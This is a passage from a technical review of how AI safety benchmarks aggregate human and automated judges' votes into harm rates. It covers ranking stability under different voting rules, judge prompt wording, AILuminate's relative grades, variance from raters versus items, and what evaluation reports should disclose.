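where C is the number of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and exactly reversed ones a tau of −1. The table gives the average harm rate and the tau with the either-judge ranking.

| Rule | General risks: harm rate | Tau | Korean topics: harm rate | Tau |
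|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either judge | 37.9% | | 30.9% | |
| GPT-5 nano alone | 33.1% | 0.94 | 21.4% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-235B alone | 24.0% | 0.52 | 23.3% | 0.85 |
| Both judges | 19.2% | 0.52 | 13.8% | 0.85 |

Changing the rule from either judge to both reorders the models, as the first column of tau values shows. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so a tau of 0.52 means that about 16 pairs swap places, and even the tau of 0.85 for Korean topics means about five swaps. Kim and colleagues nevertheless call the ranking highly stable and conclude that the rule affects the scale of the harm rates but not the order of the models. The safest and least safe models stayed the same. On general risks, the either-judge rates were 13.3% for GPT-5 nano and 61.6% for A.X-4.0-VL-Light, while the other ten models fell between 28.8% and 44.7%, close enough together that small changes can reorder them.

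Much of the reordering on general risks probably comes from largely replacing one judge's standard with the other's, rather than from the stricter threshold. Qwen flagged fewer responses, and GPT-5 nano also flagged 80% of those, so requiring both judges to agree gives nearly the same labels as using Qwen alone. Under the either-judge rule, GPT-5 nano alone accounts for 87% of the flags.

Those standards differ in what they count as unsafe, as well as in strictness. When a model wrote a sarcastic comment belittling protesting delivery workers, GPT-5 nano labeled it safe because it contained no usable instructions for causing harm, while Qwen labeled it unsafe because of its condescending tone. When another response listed techniques for manipulating public opinion, GPT-5 nano labeled it unsafe and Qwen labeled it safe. These judges could easily disagree about which is safer, a model that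 tends to insult people or one that tends to give dangerous advice.

A judge's instructions can have a similar effect. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge responses from six models under 12 differently worded prompts with the same definition of harm. The table shows three of the 12.

| Model | Lenient wording | Middle wording | Strict wording |
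|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 29.0% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 8.3% | 15.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 16.8% | 21.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 11.6% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

GPT-4.1 and Kimi are almost tied under the lenient wording, but Kimi's rate is more than three times GPT-4.1's under the strict one. One would expect this if most of GPT-4.1's flagged outputs were clear cases and many of Kimi's were borderline. GLM-5 and Sonnet swap places under the middle wording.

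Across all pairs of prompts, the average tau was 0.89. DeepSeek remained the least safe model and MiniMax the safest. But when Zhang resampled the test requests, three of the 15 pairs of models changed order between prompts more than half the time. In a second experiment with three judge models, the average tau was 0.74 and five pairs changed order that often. Most of the variation in the first experiment came from requests involving copyright, where harm rates varied by up to 39.6 percentage points between prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. The ranking would probably have been more stable without the copyright requests.

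*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) suggests why rewording a policy can matter even when a judge still ranks the items in much the same order. Judges' item scores under the original and rewritten policies had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.94, yet 2.9% to 7.4% of the items switched between pass and fail. If those items come mostly from one model, they can reverse a close comparison.

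The aggregation rule can also change whether a safety measure appears to work. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tests a patch meant to make fine-tuned models safer and scores the responses by a majority vote of three judges. When each judge scored the same responses alone, the patch's measured effect sometimes changed sign, mainly on models with one to two billion parameters. A similar problem may explain some results in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, where the measured gap between a system's ordinary safety and its safety under attack was sometimes near zero or negative. Maple and colleagues plan to investigate those gaps with an improved judge and more carefully reconciled human labels.

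Comparisons with human raters usually change other things besides the aggregation rule. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) had nine Americans rate four models' English responses and nine Mexicans rate the same models' Spanish responses to translated versions of the prompts. The average vote shares below count any rating above "not at all harmful" as a flag.

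| Model | English, US panel | Spanish, Mexican panel |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral Large | 50% | 32% |
| Qwen Omni | 31% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 11% |

Pixtral was the least safe model in English, and Qwen Omni was the least safe in Spanish. Ford and colleagues attribute the reversal to the models. They argue that the Mexican panel wasn't simply more lenient, since some types of attack succeeded more often in Spanish and others less often. That rules out uniform leniency, but the two panels may still differ in which kinds of harm they take seriously. Bilingual raters would need to judge both sets of responses to separate these explanations.

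No published comparison appears to rank several aligned models under any-rater, majority and unanimity rules using the same human votes. But Ford and colleagues have released their ratings, so anyone could rank the four models under each threshold from one rater to nine. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues published three labels per response, which would allow the same test for ten models.

### Agreement between judges in UniSAFE

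*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, provides evidence for stable rankings. Three automated judges scored each output, and three people independently rated a sample. GPT-5 ranked first for safety, Gemini 2.5 second and Qwen third, whether the ranking used the human ratings, any single judge's scores or the judges' average. Average severity ratings from people and from the judges had a correlation of 0.962 over 20 combinations of model and task.

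However, three models can be ranked in only six ways, and these three had scores that were far apart. On text-to-image prompts, the human severity ratings averaged 0.92 for GPT-5, 1.42 for Gemini and 2.14 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 3. With differences this large, most changes to the aggregation rule would leave the ranking the same.

Lee and colleagues conclude that any one of the three judges could replace the full panel, but their results for the full set of models show more disagreement. The table gives harm rates for image composition, in which a model combines two images as instructed.

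| Model | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-5 Nano as judge | Qwen 2.5 VL as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus-GEN | 15.2% | 41.0% | 28.2% |
| OmniGen2 | 16.2% | 45.0% | 17.2% |
| UniWorld-V1 | 17.1% | 42.0% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 | 34.7% | 42.6% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 38.7% | 54.4% | 37.4% |

Two of the three judges rank Nexus-GEN the safest of the five models, and the other ranks it fourth. GPT-5 Nano and Qwen disagree on the order of five of the ten pairs of models, so their rankings have a Kendall's tau of 0. The Gemini judge rates GPT-5 twice as harmful as UniWorld-V1, while the other two rate them about equally harmful.

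Image composition is an extreme case. On text-only prompts, the Gemini and GPT-5 Nano judges ranked only seven of 78 model pairs differently, for a tau of 0.82. Neither set of swaps is visible in the overall correlation, because it depends mainly on large differences between models and tasks, and the swaps are among models with similar scores.

Judges can agree on a ranking and still be wrong, because they often share mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' agreement with their accuracy on 100 harmful behaviours and found no consistent relationship.

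### STABLEVAL and changes to the panel

*Ranking stability* is how far the order of models stays the same when the panel changes. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, make it an explicit goal of aggregation. They define the stability of a rule as

$$\text{Stability} = \mathbb{E}_{R'}\big[\tau_b(\text{ranking from } R,\ \text{ranking from } R')\big]$$

where R is the full set of raters, R′ is a random subset of fixed size and τ_b is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties.

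Their rule starts from a Dawid–Skene model's probability γ_ic that item i truly belongs to category c. Instead of choosing the most probable category, STABLEVAL gives the item its *posterior expected credit*,

$$\text{credit}(i) = \sum_c \gamma_{ic}\,v(c)$$

where v(c) is the score for category c. A model's score is the average credit of its outputs. With two categories scored 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe, this average is the Dawid–Skene estimate of the harm rate.

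The method can be applied to models A and B above, with equal and very large numbers of outputs from each. It then gives an output a 19% probability of harm if one of three annotators flagged it and 98% if two did. The resulting harm rates are 7.5% for A and 7.9% for B, so the method ranks A as safer, as a majority vote does. The average vote share ranks B as safer, so the choice of rule can change the ranking even when the uncertainty in each label is kept.

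Bonagiri and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. They measured the standard deviation of each system's rank across subsets of raters, so lower numbers mean more stable rankings.

| Dataset | Systems | Unanimous items | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, chatbot answers | 6 | 16.6% | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse, abusive conversations | 2 | 78.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
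| QAGS, accuracy of summaries | 2 | 65.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR, medical summaries | 6 | 69.2% | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

STABLEVAL was the most stable method on MT-Bench, where raters disagreed most. But with the full panel, it ranked the six chatbots exactly as majority voting did, so its advantage there was repeatability. MT-Bench measures which answers people prefer, and its original labels compare pairs of answers. Bonagiri and colleagues converted these labels into "correct", "partly correct" and "incorrect". GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 swapped first and second place under one alternative conversion that counted ties as wins.

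On MSLR, STABLEVAL was slightly less stable than the other two methods, and it ranked five of the six systems differently than majority voting did. The dataset has only 39 summaries, four to eight per system, and two raters. Two raters are too few to fit a Dawid–Skene model, so the estimates depend heavily on the method's starting assumptions.

Only ConvAbuse, of the four datasets, is related to safety, and it is a weak test because it contains just two systems. Their majority-vote scores were 0.154 and 0.029, too far apart for a different panel to reverse their order. The labels also concern users' abuse of the chatbots rather than harmful replies, so the order may depend more on who used each chatbot than on how the chatbots behaved.

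The tau values in the appendix all come from simulations. The table shows the most informative ones.

| Simulated test | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, 3 labels per item | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Stability, 9 labels per item | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Tau, systems close in quality | 0.939 | 0.952 | 0.953 |
| Tau, 40% of raters adversarial | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
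| Tau, 9 labels per item | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

The last three rows seem to measure agreement with the simulated systems' true order, since converting τ to the share of correctly ordered pairs, (1 + τ)/2, gives the ranking accuracies reported elsewhere in the appendix. When systems are close in quality, majority voting misorders about 3.1% of pairs and STABLEVAL about 2.4%. The difference is larger when many raters are adversarial, but STABLEVAL is barely better than ordinary Dawid–Skene throughout.

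Bonagiri and colleagues also state that STABLEVAL consistently estimates systems' scores more accurately than majority voting. But in their table, majority voting was more accurate for panels of three, a common size in safety testing, with a mean squared error of 0.0048 compared with 0.0057 for STABLEVAL.

The STABLEVAL paper's theoretical argument also needs qualification. The paper claims that majority voting cannot be perfectly stable if a single vote decides any item. But changing the label on one item rarely reorders systems that are far apart, and in ConvAbuse the majority ranking never changed, although raters disagreed on more than a fifth of the items. The paper also proves that STABLEVAL's ranking becomes stable with enough items if its model of the raters is correct, but with two labels, the same is true of majority voting under that model. Errors would then depend only on whether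 an output is truly safe, so no borderline outputs would make the curves cross.

In real data, a ranking can stay the same across annotator panels and still be wrong. A method that discounts a minority's flags on coded slurs may rank models in the same order with every panel while overlooking the model that uses the most slurs. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that their method could obscure minority perspectives.

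### AILuminate's relative grades

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, compares each system with a reference to reduce the effect of labelling errors. The reference rate is the higher harm rate of the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system's relative score is its harm rate divided by this reference rate.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Harm rate of at most 0.1% |
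| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times |
| Poor | At least 3 times |

Ghosh and colleagues argue that the automated judges' tendency to flag safe responses also affects the reference, which substantially reduces its effect on grades. The argument holds exactly for errors that multiply every harm rate by the same factor. If the judges miss half of all harmful responses and never flag a safe one, every rate halves and the ratios between them stay the same.

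False alarms add a similar amount to every rate, so they cancel only in part. Suppose judges catch 98% of harmful responses and wrongly flag 4% of safe ones, as in the earlier example, and the reference has a true harm rate of 1%.

| True harm rate | True ratio | Deserved grade | Measured rate | Measured ratio | Grade given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.25 | Very Good | 4.2% | 0.86 | Good |
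| 1% | 1 | Good | 4.9% | 1.00 | Good |
| 4% | 4 | Poor | 7.8% | 1.57 | Fair |

The order is correct, but false alarms have pushed every ratio towards 1. With these judges, even a harmless system would have a measured rate of 4% and get only a "Good". The "Excellent" grade uses an absolute limit, so nothing offsets the judges' errors there.

Grading models relative to a reference model also doesn't remove the effect of the voting rule when the models have different proportions of borderline outputs. If model B were the reference, model A's grade would still depend on the voting rule used to combine the three raters' labels.

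| Rule | A's rate divided by B's | A's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Any rater | 2.06 | Fair |
| Average vote share | 1.04 | Good |
| Majority | 0.69 | Good |
| All raters | 0.12 | Very Good |

The order itself can be wrong if the judges make more mistakes on one system than on another. Suppose a chatbot has the same true harm rate as the reference, 1%, but explains the dangers of a request in detail before refusing, and the judges wrongly flag 8% of its safe responses instead of 4%. Its measured rate is then 8.9%, or 1.8 times the reference rate, so it gets a "Fair" and ranks below systems that are equally safe. Chouldechova and colleagues argue more generally that two rates support a claim about relative safety only if both validly measure the same thing. For relative grades, evaluators could check this by estimating the judges' error rates separately for each system, including the reference.

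## How many raters and how many items a comparison needs

Even with a fixed aggregation rule, using a different set of raters or prompts would change the harm rate and sometimes the ranking of models. How much the results vary by chance depends on how an evaluator divides a fixed number of ratings between more raters per item and more items.

### The variance of a harm rate

Suppose K raters each judge all N of a model's outputs, and the harm rate is the average vote share. Each rating then equals the overall average plus three deviations. One belongs to the item, because some outputs are worse than others. Another is the rater's general strictness. The last, the residual, is that rater's particular reaction to that item, including slips. If the deviations are independent, the variance of the harm rate is

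$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{NK}$$

where σ_I, σ_R and σ_E are the standard deviations for items, raters and residuals. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the rate that unlimited raters and items would give.

The table shows several ways to split 1,500 ratings. The standard deviations are 0.30 for items, 0.15 for raters and 0.35 for residuals. The middle columns show each term of the formula multiplied by 10,000.

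| Raters × items | Item term | Rater term | Residual term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,500 | 0.6 | 225 | 0.8 | 0.150 |
| 3 × 500 | 1.8 | 75 | 0.8 | 0.088 |
| 20 × 75 | 12 | 11 | 0.8 | 0.049 |
| 30 × 50 | 18 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 0.051 |
| 100 × 15 | 60 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.079 |

With three raters, nearly all the variance comes from which three people were chosen. Even an unlimited number of items would leave a standard error of 0.15/√3, or 8.7 percentage points. Getting below 3 points takes more than 25 raters, however many items they judge.

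The best ratio of raters to items is σ_R²/σ_I², which here is one rater for every four items. If raters are more alike, the best panel is smaller. Mishra and colleagues' two raters flagged 15.3% and 9.8% of the same responses, which suggests a standard deviation between raters of only about 4 percentage points, although two people give a very rough estimate. With 0.04 in place of 0.15, the best panel for 1,500 ratings would have about five raters. An evaluator therefore needs a small pilot in which several people rate the same items.

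The formula applies to the average vote share. A majority rate has no equally simple formula, and its value also changes with the number of raters per item, as explained in the section on thresholds.

### Sharing the items among more raters

Evaluators face this trade-off only if every rater judges every item. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, gives a version of the formula for incomplete tables. With T ratings in total,

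$$\text{Var} = \frac{\nu_I\,\sigma_I^2 + \nu_R\,\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_E^2}{T}$$

where ν_I is the average number of ratings that share an item with a given rating, counting the rating itself, and ν_R is the average number that share its rater.

Suppose 30 raters each judge 50 of 500 items, so that each item gets three ratings. Then ν_I is 3, ν_R is 50 and the standard error is 3.2 points, which is lower than for any design in the table, for the same 1,500 ratings. A study with "three raters per item" can therefore have a standard error of 8.8 points or 3.2, depending on how many people took part.

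An uneven workload reduces this advantage. If one fast rater judged all 500 items and the other 29 shared the remaining ratings equally, the standard error would rise to 5.6 points. The rater term would be as large as if about eight raters had split the work equally.

### Comparing two models with the same panel

A strict rater raises the harm rates of both models, so much of the rater's strictness cancels when an evaluator subtracts one rate from the other. Using the same prompts for both models has a similar benefit, because a provocative prompt tends to raise both rates. If every rater judges every output, the variance of the difference is

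$$\text{Var}(A-B) = 2\left[\frac{\sigma_I^2(1-\rho_I)}{N} + \frac{\sigma_R^2(1-\rho_R)}{K} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{NK}\right]$$

Here ρ_R is the correlation between a rater's strictness towards model A and towards model B, and ρ_I is the corresponding correlation for prompts. The table uses 1,500 ratings per model, the same standard deviations as before, and ρ_R = 0.8 for shared raters and ρ_I = 0.5 for shared prompts.

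| Standard error of the difference | 3 raters, 500 prompts | 30 raters, 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Different raters and prompts | 12.5 points | 7.3 points |
| Same raters, different prompts | 5.9 points | 6.4 points |
| Same raters and prompts | 5.8 points | 4.8 points |

Sharing raters helps the small panel most and, in the second row, makes it slightly better than the large one. Even the best design in the table needs a gap of about 9 points to reach significance at the 5% level.

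The rater term doesn't cancel completely, because one rater may be stricter about deflection and another about dangerous instructions. Adding prompts would only give a more precise estimate of these three raters' preference between the two models.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the same limit for automated judges. When one judge scored answers to MT-Bench questions from 0 to 5, the smallest detectable difference between two systems was 0.63 points with 30 questions and 0.54 with the benchmark's full 80. All 17 MT-Bench improvements that Anand recovered from published papers were smaller than that. Anand used a generic scoring rubric and included some weak or outdated judges, so a better design would detect smaller differences.

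Asking judges which of two answers was better nearly eliminated their disagreement about systems. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Safety evaluators could ask raters which response is more harmful and vary the order, but this would give them a ranking without a harm rate.

### Significance tests that include the raters

Standard significance tests often treat items as the only source of random error. In the example with three raters and 500 items, an interval based only on the spread of the items' vote shares would be the estimate plus or minus 3.2 points. It would contain the true rate about 28% of the time instead of the intended 95%. With 5,000 items, the interval would shrink to plus or minus 1 point and contain the true rate only about 9% of the time. Adding items makes the interval more misleading because it gets narrower while the error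 from having only three raters stays the same.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found a similar problem with automated judges. In tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for the choice of judge and prompt wording. For 141 responses to AILuminate prompts, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety rating, and judges' disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Messing projected that using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. These percentages are rough because three judges are too few to estimate variability between judges precisely.

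One remedy is to resample both raters and items. In Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap, an analyst draws raters and items separately, both with replacement, and keeps the ratings that the drawn raters gave to the drawn items. Repeating this many times shows how much the harm rate varies. To compare two models, the analyst keeps both models' ratings together for each selected rater and prompt. Owen shows that the method slightly overstates the variance when there are many raters and items. With only three raters, it understates the variance due to raters by about a third on average, so it isn't a remedy for very small panels.

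Another option is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the difference between models along with separate random effects for raters and items. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* started with such a model of the DICES ratings, in which differences between raters and between conversations together explained about 59% of the variation. The rest includes raters' individual reactions to particular conversations.

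The statistical model also needs terms that match the comparison. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) compared diabetes advice from a language model and from clinicians, with three raters per response. Its statistical model gave each rater and each case a random intercept. The rater intercepts account for how strict each rater is overall, but generalising the results to new raters would also require a term that lets some raters favour the language model more than others do.

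Leaving out a term for the shared prompt causes the opposite problem. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found that without a question-level effect, the analysis lost the benefit of giving every model the same questions, which changed some conclusions about significance. The paper suggests checking the analysis's standard error against the one from an unpaired test. If the two are almost equal even though questions vary a lot, the statistical model probably lacks a question-level effect.

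### Simulations of the trade-off

Using simulations, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that five to ten ratings per item were too few for reliable significance tests on many common metrics. With 1,000 items, comparing models by mean absolute error required at least 25 raters per item.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulations to categories such as "safe" and "unsafe". They fitted a probability distribution to each of several datasets and generated human ratings from it. Model A's answers came from the same distribution as the human ratings, and model B's came from a version with added noise. They then looked for the smallest budget at which a test could detect that A was better. The table gives results for the three datasets on toxicity, safety and offensiveness,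 with a noise level of 0.3.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues' comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| DICES | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| D3CODE | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

Accuracy here means how often a model's most common answer matches the raters'. Manhattan distance compares their full distributions of answers. On every dataset, at least one score needed at most 1,000 ratings, usually with more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual three to five raters are often too few. They recommend more items for measuring agreement with the majority and more raters for measuring the range of opinion.

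When models are compared by accuracy, adding items helps more than adding raters, partly because the simulation also takes a majority vote over each model's answers. Suppose model A gives the majority's answer 80% of the time and model B 71%. Their accuracy differs by nine points if each answers once, but the gap disappears if each answers 101 times, because both majority votes are then almost always right. Distribution-based scores keep the gap, and extra raters make it easier to see by reducing the noise in the vote shares.

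The best number of raters also depends on the statistical goal. On DICES, the Manhattan distance gave the most significant result with 80 raters per item, but the narrowest confidence interval with seven. Extra raters widened the interval, but they increased the gap between the models more.

These budgets do not transfer directly to a safety test. At 80 ratings per item, 500 ratings cover only six conversations. That can be enough in the simulation because model B is noisy on every item, but a real chatbot may fail only on medical advice or only on slurs, and six conversations could easily miss such a failure. The simulations also compare models that predict human labels, such as safety classifiers, rather than comparing chatbots by their harm rates.

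### Tracking raters across items

The earlier simulations treated every rating as if it came from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, May 2026) corrected this by resampling real votes. One version of the simulation drew new raters for each item, as before. The other used the same panel for all items, which is possible with DICES because every rater judged every conversation. The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result on DICES.

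| Score | New raters for each item | Same raters throughout | Same raters, smaller gap between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | Not significant even with 50,000 |
| Mean absolute error | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item | 2,500 ratings, 100 per item |
| F1 | 2,500 ratings, 40 per item | 2,500 ratings, 40 per item | 50,000 ratings, 100 per item |

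Tracking raters didn't change the budget for accuracy, but it raised the p-value from 0.019 to 0.045, just below the usual 0.05 cutoff. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good. For mean absolute error, which here compares vote shares, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100. The study tested no more than 100, so the best number could be higher.

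The version with new raters for each item also needed 5,000 ratings for accuracy, so the increase from 1,000 in *Forest vs Tree* must have another cause. The new study used real votes instead of a fitted distribution and added noise to model B differently. Its results also weaken the rule that more items help accuracy more than extra raters per item, because the best result on DICES now used 40 raters per item. On Kumar and colleagues' comments, one rater per item was still best for accuracy, but the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 when the simulation preserved the original batches of 20 comments rated by the same people.

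### Why one rating per item worked for translation

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), a study of machine translation, makes a different recommendation. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three translators rating each document. The researchers simulated smaller studies by sampling these ratings, then checked whether repeated studies ranked the systems consistently. Consistent rankings are also the goal of STABLEVAL.

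For the same number of ratings, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Having the same person rate every system's translation of a document also helped, roughly doubling stability for English–German compared with assigning translations freely.

The main difference from the simulations is that Riley and colleagues needed only each system's average score, so they did not have to know how opinion divided on any one document. Having the same person rate all systems also removed much of the effect of some raters being stricter than others.

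When everyone on a panel rates every item, collecting one rating per item means using a single rater. But the translation studies divided the documents among pools of six or seven people, so they could reduce the ratings per document without relying on one person. In the earlier example, if 30 raters divided 1,500 items with one rating per item, the standard error would be 3.0 points, slightly lower than the 3.2 points for three ratings on each of 500 items.

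The raters were also trained professionals who used a detailed error scheme, and Riley and colleagues caution that other tasks may need a different design. They had only three ratings per document, so they could not test panels of ten or more.

A sensible way to rank chatbots by average vote share is to use many prompts and many raters, with each rater judging every model's response to the prompts they receive. One rating per response can be enough for this ranking, but not for taking a majority vote or finding which responses divide people. An evaluator who also wants to do those things could collect 20 or more ratings for each response in a random subset.

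### What a report should disclose

To reproduce a harm rate, another team needs to know how the evaluator chose the outputs and the raters, and how the evaluator calculated the rate from the raters' votes.

| Information to disclose | Why another team needs it |
|---|---|
| Number and source of prompts, model version and sampling settings | To test comparable outputs |
| Number of different raters, ratings per item and items per rater | To calculate the rater term |
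| Whether the same people judged every model | To know how much strictness cancels |
| Recruitment, training and relevant rater characteristics | To recruit from the same population |
| Exact questions and guidelines | To ask for the same kind of judgement |
| Raters removed, with reasons | To apply the same exclusions |
| Threshold, weights and treatment of ties, "unsure" votes and multiple questions | To turn votes into the same rate |
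| Standard error, and whether it includes raters as well as items | To judge whether a new result really differs |

For an automated judge, the report should also include the model version, the full prompt, the number of repeated runs and the human labels used to check it. Published work often omits these details. Anand audited 227 papers that compared systems using automated judges. About 91% named the judge, but only 39% specified its version, 46% reported any uncertainty and 20% stated whether the evaluation was repeated.

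*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* discloses much more about its human raters. It describes three phases of data collection, the number of raters in each, and the checks that led to 31 exclusions. Phase had the strongest association with the ratings. The cause is unclear because the third phase used different conversations and recruited raters differently. Readers would not have known about the difference between phases if the paper had reported only the combined total.

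Ideally, the evaluator would also publish the individual votes. If privacy prevents that, a report can still give the variance terms and a precise summary. For the design with 30 raters and 500 items, it could state that each rater judged 50 randomly assigned responses and each response received three ratings. It could then give the average vote share as 38%, with a 95% interval of 32% to 44% that accounts for variation among both raters and responses.
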